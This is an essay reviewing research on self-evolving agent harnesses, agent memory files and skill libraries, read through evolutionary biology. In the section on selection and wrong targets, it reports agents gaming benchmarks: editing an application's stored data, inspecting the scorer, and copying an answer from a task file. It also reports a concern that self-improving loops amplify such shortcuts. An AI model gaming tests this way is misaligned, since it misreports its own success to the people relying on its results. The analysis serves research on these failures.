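5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the others.

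The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects. After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of them, compared with 20.0% for the first. The improvements included an editing tool that could show and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and a procedure in which the agent made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose among them. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

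Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the loop by removing them one at a time. In one version, the original agent made every change, so the agents got better at fixing bugs while the agent that modified them did not. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. Another version had no archive and always built on its latest version, so a single bad change made every later improvement harder. Both did worse than the full system. The ancestry of the best agent also shows the archive's value. Scores in that line fell below the parent's twice, at iterations 4 and 56, before it recovered and overtook all the others. A rule that always kept the best version so far would have ended the line at iteration 4.

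Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the first harness and the evolved one, with the same code in each case:

| Model | First harness | Evolved harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during evolution) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

The evolved harness improved every model, so much of what it gained lies in its code and is available to whichever model runs it. The size of the gain still depends on the model. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 10 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor of the model that the harness evolved with, gained four times as much. The order of the models reverses here too. In the first harness, o3-mini's lead was only eight problems out of 200 and could be luck, but its 26-point deficit in the evolved harness is too large for that. The code may suit the habits of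 Claude models, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been the more capable model and the first harness held it back. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The evolved harnesses also outperformed the first agent on benchmarks they had not evolved on. The harness evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The harness evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the first agent scored 20.0%.

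### DarwinX

The Darwin Gödel Machine adds any child that can still edit code to its archive, even if the child has lost other abilities. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves a gap, because a change that fixes one kind of task often breaks another without anyone noticing. They also mention successors that changed other parts of the loop: HyperAgents extends it beyond coding, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the whole branch that descends from it, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. DarwinX, from Salesforce, changes the rule for admitting a child to the archive. It starts from the company's own agent, Monet, and keeps the model frozen throughout.

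The rule starts from solve rates. If variant v solves task t in three of five attempts, its rate p(v, t) is 0.6. For a child c and its parent p, the change on each task is

Δₜ = p(c, t) − p(p, t)

DarwinX adds up all the changes to get the net gain g, and separately adds up only the losses to get the regression R:

g(c) = Σ Δₜ

R(c) = Σ max(−Δₜ, 0)

A child qualifies if g(c) > 0 and R(c) ≤ δ, where δ is a small tolerance. Take four tasks and two children, with invented numbers and δ = 0.3:

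| Task | Parent | Child 1 | Child 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Net gain g | | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Regression R | | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Child 1 qualifies. Child 2 has the larger net gain and would be chosen on average score alone, but it does not qualify because it lost a task that its parent always solved.

After a child meets the rule, an AI agent acting as verifier reads the evidence from the child's runs and decides whether to promote the child or revert the change. The system then tests a promoted child again, with more attempts, on tasks that its ancestors could solve. Only children that pass this second test can steer the search. The retest is needed because an agent can succeed by luck. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time, it will succeed in three attempts out of three about 6% of the time. With ten such tasks,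 there is nearly an even chance that at least one will look reliably solved.

To choose the next parent, DarwinX adds up the gains along each line of descent, so a variant c with parent p has the total G(c) = G(p) + g(c). It uses these totals because different variants face different subsets of tasks, which would make raw scores misleading. It usually picks the confirmed variant with the highest total, but sometimes picks from the wider population. To decide on edits, the system mostly examines failed runs. If the agent solves a task only some of the time, the system compares its successful and failed runs. If the agent never solves the task, the system can study how a stronger solver did it.

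DarwinX also keeps variants that are worse overall, because one of them may be the only variant that solves some task. It can merge two or more variants by adding all their edits to the code of a common ancestor, and it keeps the merged variant only if it solves every task that any of its parents solved. Sexual reproduction can similarly combine useful mutations that arose in different animals, but DarwinX's standard is much stricter, since the offspring of two good parents often lack some of the strengths of each.

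Zhang and colleagues tested DarwinX on four benchmarks, moving the final test further each time from the tasks that guided the search:

| Benchmark | Harness evolved on | Final test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | the same 89 tasks | 89 tasks | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld (command-line tasks) | 94 tasks | 41 other tasks | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| WebArena-Infinity (web applications) | 300 synthetic tasks | 1,260 real tasks | 43.5% | 93.0% |
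| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 500 bugs | 80.8% | 84.2% |

The frozen model was GPT-5.5 for Terminal-Bench and WebArena-Infinity, and Claude Opus 4.8 for the other two benchmarks. The gains average about 17 points, but only about 6 without WebArena-Infinity. Monet began as a coding agent, so its harness was poorly suited to browsers. A harness made for browsers scored 86.1% with the same model, and the gain over that harness is about 7 points, close to the gains on the two command-line benchmarks.

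The SWE-bench result is the most interesting for a swap experiment because the harness evolved on another benchmark with GPT-5.5, then ran unchanged on SWE-bench with a different model. It solved 421 of 500 bugs. But the 80.8% in the table belongs to a different reference harness, not to Monet before evolution, so the comparison does not measure what evolution added. Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding that the same agent's score on this benchmark can vary by 2 to 6 points between runs. The 3.4-point lead shows that the harness kept working with a new benchmark and model, and perhaps little more.

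The TerminalWorld evidence is similarly weak. The evolved harness solved 28 of the 41 test tasks and Monet's original harness solved 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45). The evidence for merging comes from the same result. Four specialised variants solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 tasks, and the harness that combined variants solved 28. On WebArena-Infinity, DarwinX reverted every merge it tried, so the whole improvement came from an unbranched sequence of single edits. Nobody has run DarwinX with and without merging under the same budget, and Zhang and colleagues say that the contributions of the archive, the choice of parents and the merging have not been separated.

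The best evidence is for the harness as a whole. On Terminal-Bench, 36 tasks improved, 43 stayed the same and 9 got worse. On the six tasks that the evolved harness newly solved, it used about four times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as the original, while on tasks that both could solve, the number of steps hardly changed. All seven skills that evolution added are instructions for the agent to work out what a finished answer must satisfy and to check its work against that before stopping. None of them contains knowledge about a subject, which may be why the harness still worked on a benchmark that was new to it.

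### Harness text as the inherited material

Zhang and colleagues write in a footnote that they mean the "natural selection" in the title of *DarwinX* "literally, not as a metaphor". Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection support them on the main point: variants of the harness differ, the differences affect which variants the system builds on, and a child starts as a copy of its parent's text with a small addition.

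The word "natural" is less accurate. People chose the benchmarks, wrote the admission rule and set the tolerance, and an AI agent decides each promotion. In Müller and colleagues' terms, this is a breeder scenario. The variation isn't blind either, since a model reads the failures and writes an edit to fix them. The harness is still a lineage, just as dogs bred by people are.

By Dawkins's condition, the harness text plays the gene's part within the experiment, and what the agent does with its tools is the phenotype, though applying the condition to harnesses is an extrapolation. Suppose that the 80 agents in an archive score between 10% and 50%. The weights help to produce every score, as food and sand help to produce every burrow, but they can't explain why the scores differ, because all the agents have the same weights. The differences come from the harness text and from chance. Of the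 two, only the text passes to the next generation, and the archive contains more copies of an edit when the edit helps.

The comparison is closer still in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its agents write their own children. An edit that improves an agent's coding makes the agent more likely to become a parent, and it will probably write better children too. When the original agent wrote every child instead, only the first effect remained, and progress tapered off. An agent that breaks its own editing tool is the equivalent of a sterile animal, and the system discards it.

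Harness lineages can also evolve in ways that are rare or impossible for animals. A search can return to an archived version that lost out 50 iterations earlier and build new versions from it, which is like reviving an extinct species. When DarwinX learns from a stronger solver's successful run, the lineage gains a trait from an unrelated agent. Bacteria exchange genes in a somewhat similar way, but animals rarely do.

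A lineage can still be part of a larger agent while it lasts. The harness does well on some of the tests drawn from Clark and Chalmers's notebook and Turner's mound. The model cannot act without it, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that some models and harnesses fit each other closely. But the harness does not share the model's fate, which is another of the tests. A harness that evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the model that replaced it, and Zhang and colleagues suggest treating a DarwinX harness as an asset that outlives a generation of models. The pairing therefore looks more like a house and its successive tenants than like an animal and its lungs.

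### The model as builder

All of this treats the model as a fixed background, but in both systems a language model wrote the edits to the harness. A mouse's genes also stay the same while it digs, and its burrow still reflects them. Testing whether a harness reflects the model that wrote it requires comparing different models, as Weber and colleagues compared oldfield mice with deer mice.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, ran close to that experiment. They kept one model fixed as the user of the harness and varied the model that improved it, which they call the evolver. All nine evolvers started from the same minimal harness, which had one tool for running commands and another for submitting an answer. They had the same limits on time and rounds, and the same 160 practice tasks to test their changes on. When an evolver finished, Huang and colleagues froze its last version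 and measured how well the fixed model did with it on 448 new tasks. These involved web searches and hard knowledge questions, office work, and a mixture of general jobs. Here are five of the nine, with the starting harness and one that human engineers built:

| Who wrote the harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting harness) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
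| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Every evolver improved the harness, and the best came within about a point of the human engineers. The gains ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points, although the same model used the harness each time. So different models do build different harnesses, which is the first half of Dawkins's condition. This result is coarser than those of the mouse work. Gemma and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in size, training data and billions of weights, so comparing them is like comparing two species of mouse before any crossing. Nobody has yet done the equivalent of moving one stretch of DNA, for instance by training a single habit into a model and looking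 for it in the harnesses the model writes.

About four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's overall gain came from search tasks, where the starting harness could not properly browse the web and almost any evolver could help. In office work, which needs very specific procedures, the best evolver gained only 3.3 points. In general tasks, three of the nine evolvers ended with the same score they started with.

Huang and colleagues ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 different harnesses, dropped those where the quality of the harness made no difference, and favoured those where it made the most. That makes sense for a test of harness-building, but it means that a gain of 16.6 points overstates how much a better harness would help on ordinary work. The selection could also have affected the rankings. Four models wrote the 12 harnesses, and three of them (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2) then took the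 top three places. Those three may simply be the strongest, but tasks chosen because they separate the four models' harnesses could also favour the kind of harness that those models write.

In Evo-Bench, the evolver proposes changes and also decides what to build on, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine and DarwinX a separate program decides which versions to keep. Huang and colleagues found that Evo-Bench's evolvers tended to discover a good structure early and later add changes that made it worse. A rule like DarwinX's, which rejects edits that do too much harm, would probably have caught some of these changes.

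The second half of Dawkins's condition requires the harness's success to spread the model that wrote it, and here the case for an extended phenotype fails. Nothing that happens to the harness during these experiments makes any weights more or less common. Outside the experiments, the benefit isn't limited to the model that wrote the harness either. When Huang and colleagues moved the evolved harnesses to other models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, those models also improved. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harness, and OpenAI's o3-mini used it to solve the problems. In the notation of the beaver calculation, k, the share of the benefit that goes only to the builder, is close to zero.

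A company could raise k by choosing its next model according to Evo-Bench rank and training successors from it. Models that write good harnesses would then leave more descendants than models that don't, just as silk breeders who choose cocoons also choose moths. Developers could also fit a harness to one model so closely that rivals gain nothing from it. The Provider Adapter is a step in this direction because it relies on hidden reasoning that only the developer's own systems can store and return. But companies build those features mainly by hand, so the harness's success still spreads the engineers' work as much as the model's.

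The tools that a model writes for itself during a task are a better candidate for an extended phenotype. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, an experimental harness where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find paths, another for combat, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs depend on the model much as a burrow depends on the mouse, and they help the model that wrote them. ARC Prize asks readers to treat the scores as the joint result of the model and its tools. The programs would fully meet Dawkins's condition only if such scores decided which models developers copied and extended.

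### Better search, wrong target

Selection can only improve a harness on what the score measures. TerminalWorld shows this problem even with honest scoring. During evolution, the score on the practice tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the score on the 41 unseen tasks rose by about 7 points, so most of the apparent progress was a better fit to the practice tasks. The variant that fitted those tasks best was also not the one that did best on the unseen tasks.

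More searching does not cure this, and by Lo and Zhao's theorem it only brings a wrongly rewarded behaviour sooner. A simple calculation makes the result plausible. Suppose that a fraction q of the proposed edits contain a shortcut that passes the test without doing the work, and that the test always ranks such an edit first. If the system tries n edits in each round, the average number of rounds before it adopts a shortcut is

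1 / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

With q = 2%, a system takes 50 rounds on average if it tries one edit per round, five or six if it tries ten, and between one and two if it tries 50. A bigger budget helps only if the test can detect the shortcut.

The safety section of *Darwin Gödel Machine* raises the same concern that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a self-improving loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and report no sign of harmful behaviour. They also let agents rewrite their own tools, but not change the archive or the way parents are chosen. In *DarwinX* the tested agents did look for shortcuts, and the effect of evolution on them is encouraging but hard to interpret.

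In WebArena-Infinity, the agent writes code that controls a browser, which makes cheating easy. For example, it can change the application's stored data directly instead of using the application, or inspect the scoring system. The DarwinX team checked the runs with an automated detector and then with a second model acting as judge. Before evolution, 293 of 1,260 runs broke the rules, and 120 of those still passed the benchmark's own checks. After evolution, 17 runs broke the rules, all by changing stored data in the same application. The model was frozen throughout, so its weights alone did not determine how often it cheated.

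Safeguards that operated while the agent was running may have helped reduce the cheating, as the DarwinX team acknowledges. The experiment did not separate their effect from that of the evolved skills, so it does not show that selection removed the cheating. The new harness also gave the agent an honest method for tasks on which it had previously got stuck, but this would reduce cheating only while the honest method was the easier way to pass. The team reviewed 370 successful runs on Terminal-Bench and confirmed one shortcut. After its attempts at research failed, the agent copied the answer from a file that came with the task.

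Selection for passing a test can remove shortcuts or spread them, depending on whether the test detects them, and the harness text would preserve either result. A company that reuses an evolved harness with its next model therefore transfers the harness's good and bad habits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40 points from code it had no part in writing, and it could have acquired a shortcut the same way. Testing the new weights in a clean harness would not reveal a shortcut stored in the evolved one.

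## Memory files and skill libraries that outlast a session

When a harness evolves on a benchmark, a program scores each new version and discards the ones that don't work. An agent's notes usually get no such check. The agent writes them during ordinary work, and the scaffold loads them in the next session whether they are right or wrong.

### What agents write down and when they read it

A frozen model keeps nothing between sessions, so whatever the agent learns has to be stored outside it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* traces how developers came to put more of it into files. At first they relied on the weights, where changing a single fact, such as who leads a country, means retraining the model or editing it at the risk of side effects. Then they put facts into the prompt, and later they built stores and software that choose what goes into the prompt. The review borrows the cognitive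 scientist Donald Norman's idea that a good aid changes the task. With a shopping list, a shopper has to recognise items instead of recalling them, though their memory is no better. Similarly, a model that reads "start the database before testing" only has to apply the advice.

The review sorts agent memory into four kinds. For the coding agent, *working context* would be a line such as "two tests still fail in the payments module". *Episodic* memory records what happened in a particular run, such as Tuesday's tests failing because the database was off. *Semantic* memory holds general facts, such as the rule about the database. *Personalised* memory holds facts about people, such as a manager's preference for short summaries.

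Agents can also store whole procedures as skills. In *SkillsBench* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues define a skill as a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The file begins with a name and a one-line description, which the agent uses to decide whether to open the rest. This saves many tokens, since a typical skill is about 1,800 tokens long and loading a hundred of them in every session would take 180,000. The agent in *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) writes one skill after each task and searches its saved skills before the next, so it can use what it learned on earlier tasks.

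These files differ in who can read them:

| File | Usual writer | When it enters the prompt | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | the agent | every session | people and agents on the project |
| Repository instruction file | developers, or a model they ask to draft it | every session | anyone with access to the code |
| Private skill | people or the agent | when the agent opens it | the team |
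| Public skill | anyone | when the agent opens it | everyone |

Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills. The skills they scored for quality averaged 6.2 on a 12-point scale.

A skill is useful only if the agent opens it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with a collection of 34,000 skills. The agents often failed to load a suitable skill even when it was in their folder, and did worse when they had to pick it out from among distracting ones or search for it. Unless the skills were chosen for the task, the agents did little better than with no skills. Li and colleagues, however, report that when a few suitable skills are at hand, finding the right one is usually not the bottleneck.

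### Trails that work as memory

Agents can also benefit from traces that nobody meant as notes. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, study this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They call an observation o an *artifact* of another observation o′ if any agent that sees o must have seen o′ earlier:

P(o′ was seen earlier | o is seen now) = 1

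Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain that she once saw it unfolded.

The main theorem says that an agent can forget whatever an artifact already guarantees. Let H be a history that contains both o and o′, and let H′ be the same history without o′. Write I(X; Y) for the information that Y gives about X. Then

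I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′) + I(next observation; o′ | H′)

The last term is the information o′ adds to H′. It is zero because H′ contains o, which establishes that o′ occurred. The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation as well as the full one does. If a history contains k artifacts that point to k different earlier observations, the agent can drop all k of those observations.

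A notes file doesn't quite meet this definition. A user could have typed the line about the database, or the model could have made up the failure, so the line makes an earlier failure likely but not certain. Martin and colleagues leave for future work the case of artifacts that carry only partial information.

Their experiments put a simulated agent on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, each with its own faint pattern of random pixels. The agent sees the squares around it and earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a hidden goal, after which it starts again. The simplest agents learn one weight per visible pixel for each action, so an agent with 16 weights sees only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs:

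| What is visible on the grid | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path that veers off before the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

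Martin and colleagues say that an agent has *externalised memory* if it does at least as well as a larger agent that sees no artifacts. An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights that could not, and about as much as one with 400. Small neural networks also benefited, but less.

In the last row, the agent leaves the trail itself. With 256 weights and a trail, it beat an agent with 400 weights and no trail. This was the only size at which the trail passed the team's statistical test. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal, not for leaving or following a trail, so Martin and colleagues call the effect unintentional. That is a fair description of how the agent read the trail, but leaving it took no learning, because the simulation drew the trail wherever the agent went.

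The other rows suggest that "memory" is not the right word for all of the marks. A path that leads the wrong way helped the largest agents as much as the shortest path did, and landmarks helped too. The agents were therefore not simply following lines, and the marks probably made squares easier to tell apart. Landmarks placed by an experimenter work like a map and record nothing about the agent's past. Only the fading trail is clearly a record of what the agent did.

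Codebases contain many such trails. A half-finished function shows the next session where the work stopped, even if nobody wrote a note about it.

### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether deliberate notes help. They collected 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river records, from eight fields and paired them with skills that people had written. A program checked the answers. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

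For three of the combinations, the model also tried tasks with skills it had written itself. In one session it read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. In a second session, the same model started afresh and tried the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Model's own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
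| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did 8 to 12 points worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues read the logs of some of the most extreme cases to find out why. In ten of twelve logs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned the skills. Unopened skills can't have misled the model, so some of the drop with those two harnesses probably comes from other differences in the set-up. With Claude Code, the model sometimes used up the run writing skills before it had produced an answer.

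Models could trust their own skills too much. In one skill, a model had written that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. Two runs used the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. Li and colleagues add that the checker now accepts the millimetre reading as well, so the task may have been ambiguous. The clearest success was also weak evidence of learning, because that skill listed the exact faults in the program the model was about to repair.

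This test is hard for a model and is an odd way to test memory. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model writes the skills after seeing the task and uses them at once, so they never form a lasting library. The model also hasn't attempted the task yet, so it has no experience to record. The coding agent, by contrast, based its line about the database on forty minutes of failed tests. The result in *SkillsBench* suggests that a model can't gain expertise it lacks by writing itself instructions, but it is weaker evidence about notes that record what happened.

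Skills distilled from experience do better. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a skill memory that evolved on one mid-sized model and was then given unchanged to others. On a retail customer service test, it raised the original model's score by 23.3 points and Claude Opus 5's by 15.6. Several other models showed no measurable gain. On a similar airline test, the memory added one point to Opus 5's score, which was already close to 90%.

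*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) compared skills drawn from one model's work with skills drawn from several. The mixed skills scored 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for single-model skills. Weaker models were better sources than stronger ones, perhaps because their logs contain more mistakes to learn from. Scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points when researchers moved a skill for reading PDF files between product managers, who wanted summaries, and data scientists, who wanted the data.

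Agents seem to carry over mostly good working habits between tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), agents used memories from one kind of coding task on another. The useful memories were instructions to inspect, edit and verify in that order, or to respect a required output format. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains.

### Instruction files in code repositories

More than 60,000 public code repositories contain an instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md. The harness loads it in every session, as it does the notes file. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files with four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. They used 300 tasks from well-known repositories that had no instruction file and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written one. Each agent worked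 without a file, with a file its own model had drafted from the code, and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

The model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, differences that could easily be due to chance. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%, which could also be due to chance, but they did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). Model-written files made each task 20% to 23% more expensive. Files from a stronger model were no better overall, helping weaker agents slightly on one set and hurting them slightly on the other.

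The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, they ran it 1.6 times per task on average, and when no file mentioned it, they almost never did. The extra instructions led to more testing and searching, which raised the cost without fixing more bugs. Most model-written files described how the repository was organised, but this didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. All the repositories were in Python, which models know well from training, so files may help more with less common languages.

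*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no context file, a file loaded every time, and reference pages they could open when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of attempts respectively, and Codex in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The test had only 17 tasks and 288 runs, and Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time. The failures that came closest to passing were mostly due to faulty engineering, which no fact about the repository would have fixed.

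In one repository, the instruction file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file loaded, and the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri treats this as exploratory because it covers only five tasks and Codex showed no such saving. The line about the database is similar advice, which probably saves the agent forty minutes each morning without changing which bugs it can fix.

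### A new model inherits the notes

Suppose the company now replaces the coding agent's model. On the first morning, the scaffold adds sixty lines written by the old model to the new model's prompt. The new model therefore starts the database before testing, although it has never seen the tests fail. It also acts on the few lines that are wrong.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, ran this swap in a controlled form. They wrote 48 artificial histories of events, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so that no model could know them from training. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each condensed every history into notes. Both then answered the questions from their own notes and from the other's:

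| Who wrote the notes | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen lost 13.3 points when it inherited Llama's notes, and Llama gained 9.9 when it inherited Qwen's. Qwen's notes are better whichever model reads them, and the two models read about equally well. The interaction, calculated as for the harnesses, is 13.3 − 9.9 = 3.4 points, so how much the notes help depends much more on which model wrote them than on whether the reader wrote them itself. This explains the table more simply than Goyal and Ray's conclusion that notes are closely tied to the model that wrote them, though their advice that developers test each direction of an upgrade separately is sound.

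Other measurements support this. In a preliminary trial, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% and were longer. Goyal and Ray trace about 80% of the notes' shortfall to the writing stage, where the model omitted or garbled facts. A partial attempt to reword the notes in the new reader's style recovered none of the shortfall. Both models did far better with the full history, scoring 71% for Llama and 91% for Qwen.

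When the researchers instead supplied a form with set fields for the notes and the models only filled in the values, it hardly mattered which model had done so. The largest change after a swap was about a tenth of a point. The researchers had designed the form around these questions, and real work is less tidy, but the result shows that a format people design can remove most of a model's influence on its notes.

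Information the old model left out of its notes is hard to recover. Rewriting the inherited notes never brought the new model to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes, in any of the 48 cases. When the original history was still available, Qwen reached that level in 34 cases, while Llama always ran out of output space first. Both models are much weaker than the ones companies now use, and answering questions about random codes is unlike fixing bugs, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. The limit on repair still applies, because no later model can recover a fact from notes that never mentioned it. If a company deletes its session logs, the new model has only what the old one wrote down.

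A test of a habit, such as starting the database first, needs the same four combinations as a test of recall, plus a run of each model with an empty file to show what it does without notes.

The notes also change after the swap. If the new model deletes or rewrites a tenth of the remaining old lines each month, regardless of which are right, about 17 of the original sixty (0.9¹², or 28%) will remain after a year. A wrong line is as likely to survive as a right one unless somebody checks.

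### Whether it is still the same agent

Users would probably say that their agent had got a new model, much as a firm gets a new manager. Perrier and Bennett doubt that the agent was stable to begin with. They set four conditions for a stable agent: observers can tell it apart from its surroundings, it stays recognisably the same during a run, it stays recognisably the same from one run to another, and its actions and descriptions don't contradict each other.

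In Perrier and Bennett's view, a memory store doesn't meet these conditions, because for the model it is "just another form of context". The model may still contradict the store's contents, and a slight change in wording can alter its behavior. If two agents use the same model with different notes, it is also unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. A single agent can also switch between stores as its work requires. Perrier and Bennett think scaffolding reduces the instability but can't remove it, because the sensitivity to wording that causes it also makes the models versatile.

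They grant that none of this may matter for low-risk uses as long as the agent works, but they want developers to measure how stable an agent is before trusting it with serious decisions. The swap results are a start on such measurements. In Goyal and Ray's test, what the system could remember depended mostly on which model wrote the notes. But without skills, the models in *SkillsBench* passed from 16% to over 50% of the tasks, so ability depends heavily on the model. After an upgrade, the agent therefore keeps most of its old memories and acquires new abilities.

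Perrier and Bennett also observe that corporations keep their identity through stable institutions such as the law. A coding agent could persist in a similar way if the company running it replaced its model but kept its name, notes and permissions together. Its identity would then depend on how the company runs it and couldn't be determined from the weights alone.

### Private notes

Judging by the swap, the notes file meets only the first half of Dawkins's condition for an extended phenotype. Different models do write different notes, as Qwen and Llama did, but the notes' success doesn't spread the weights that produced them. Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so a rival can gain more from a model's notes than the model gains from the rival's. A developer could change this by storing notes in a form that only its own models can read, since users would then lose their notes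 if they left. But the trend is in the other direction, as some companies already let users export their memory and take it elsewhere.

Ecological inheritance fits better, because the new model starts work in surroundings that an unrelated model left behind, and those surroundings can affect which model the company keeps. Suppose the company uses Llama and tries Qwen on the existing notes. Llama scores 37.6% and Qwen 33.9%, so the company stays with Llama, although Qwen would have scored 47.2% with its own notes. Llama's notes have tilted the choice in its favour, even though they are worse than Qwen's would have been. This meets the second of the three criteria for niche construction, that the change must influence selection. It also gives Llama's weights a small advantage, but only because Llama was there first, and the advantage would disappear if the company rebuilt the notes from the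 original history. The third criterion, that later models change in response, would require developers to train on such choices, and one company's notes are unlikely to have that much influence.

The notes could also be part of a larger agent. Upadhyaya's *The World as Memory* treats a coding agent's whole repository as Otto's notebook. The private notes do well on several of the seven tests, such as ready access and having few other users. If the model relies on its notes as readily as the two runs relied on the millimetre script, they also pass the trust test, to the user's detriment. They do worse on upkeep, because wrong lines can stay for weeks, and on fit, because another model can read them about as well. They also outlast the model, which they should not do if they are part of its larger agent.

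That last failure disappears if the larger agent is the whole arrangement the company maintains, in which the model is a replaceable part too. *Externalization in LLM Agents* treats the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and leaves aside what an agent really is. This practical view is enough for testers. While one model is using the notes, testers should test the model and notes as a unit. When the company replaces the model, ecological inheritance is the better description, and the old notes need a test of their own.

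### Public skill libraries

A public skill library is much harder to regard as part of any agent. Millions of agents can read the same skill, and by Sterelny's argument about shared supports, a resource that everyone uses is not part of each user. An agent that often fails to open a suitable skill also doesn't rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that agents rarely opened some of the human-written skills in *SkillsBench* and succeeded just as often without them.

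A skill library is not any model's extended phenotype. People write many of the skills, and the best skills in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* came from the combined work of several models. Any model can use the skills afterwards, so their success doesn't help any one set of weights spread.

The library fits the idea of a constructed niche well, because contributors improve a common resource and models that none of them had in mind inherit it. Skills can also stay usable as tasks get harder. In *SkillCraft* (2026), agents saved skills while solving easy tasks, and 97% to 100% of calls to those skills still ran without error on harder ones. Models appear to change in response to the library too. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude models have been trained to be aware of the skill format, which may help them use skills. The format has therefore influenced later weights,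 although no one has shown that any particular skill has.

Individual skills could also form lineages. People copy a skill, change a few lines and publish the result, and users can pass on the versions that work. But an average quality of 6.2 out of 12 suggests that any selection is weak, and no rule like DarwinX's removes a skill that makes agents worse at something. The number of skills in the library doesn't show descent. Showing it would require tracing which skills people copied from which, and checking whether they copied the useful ones more often.

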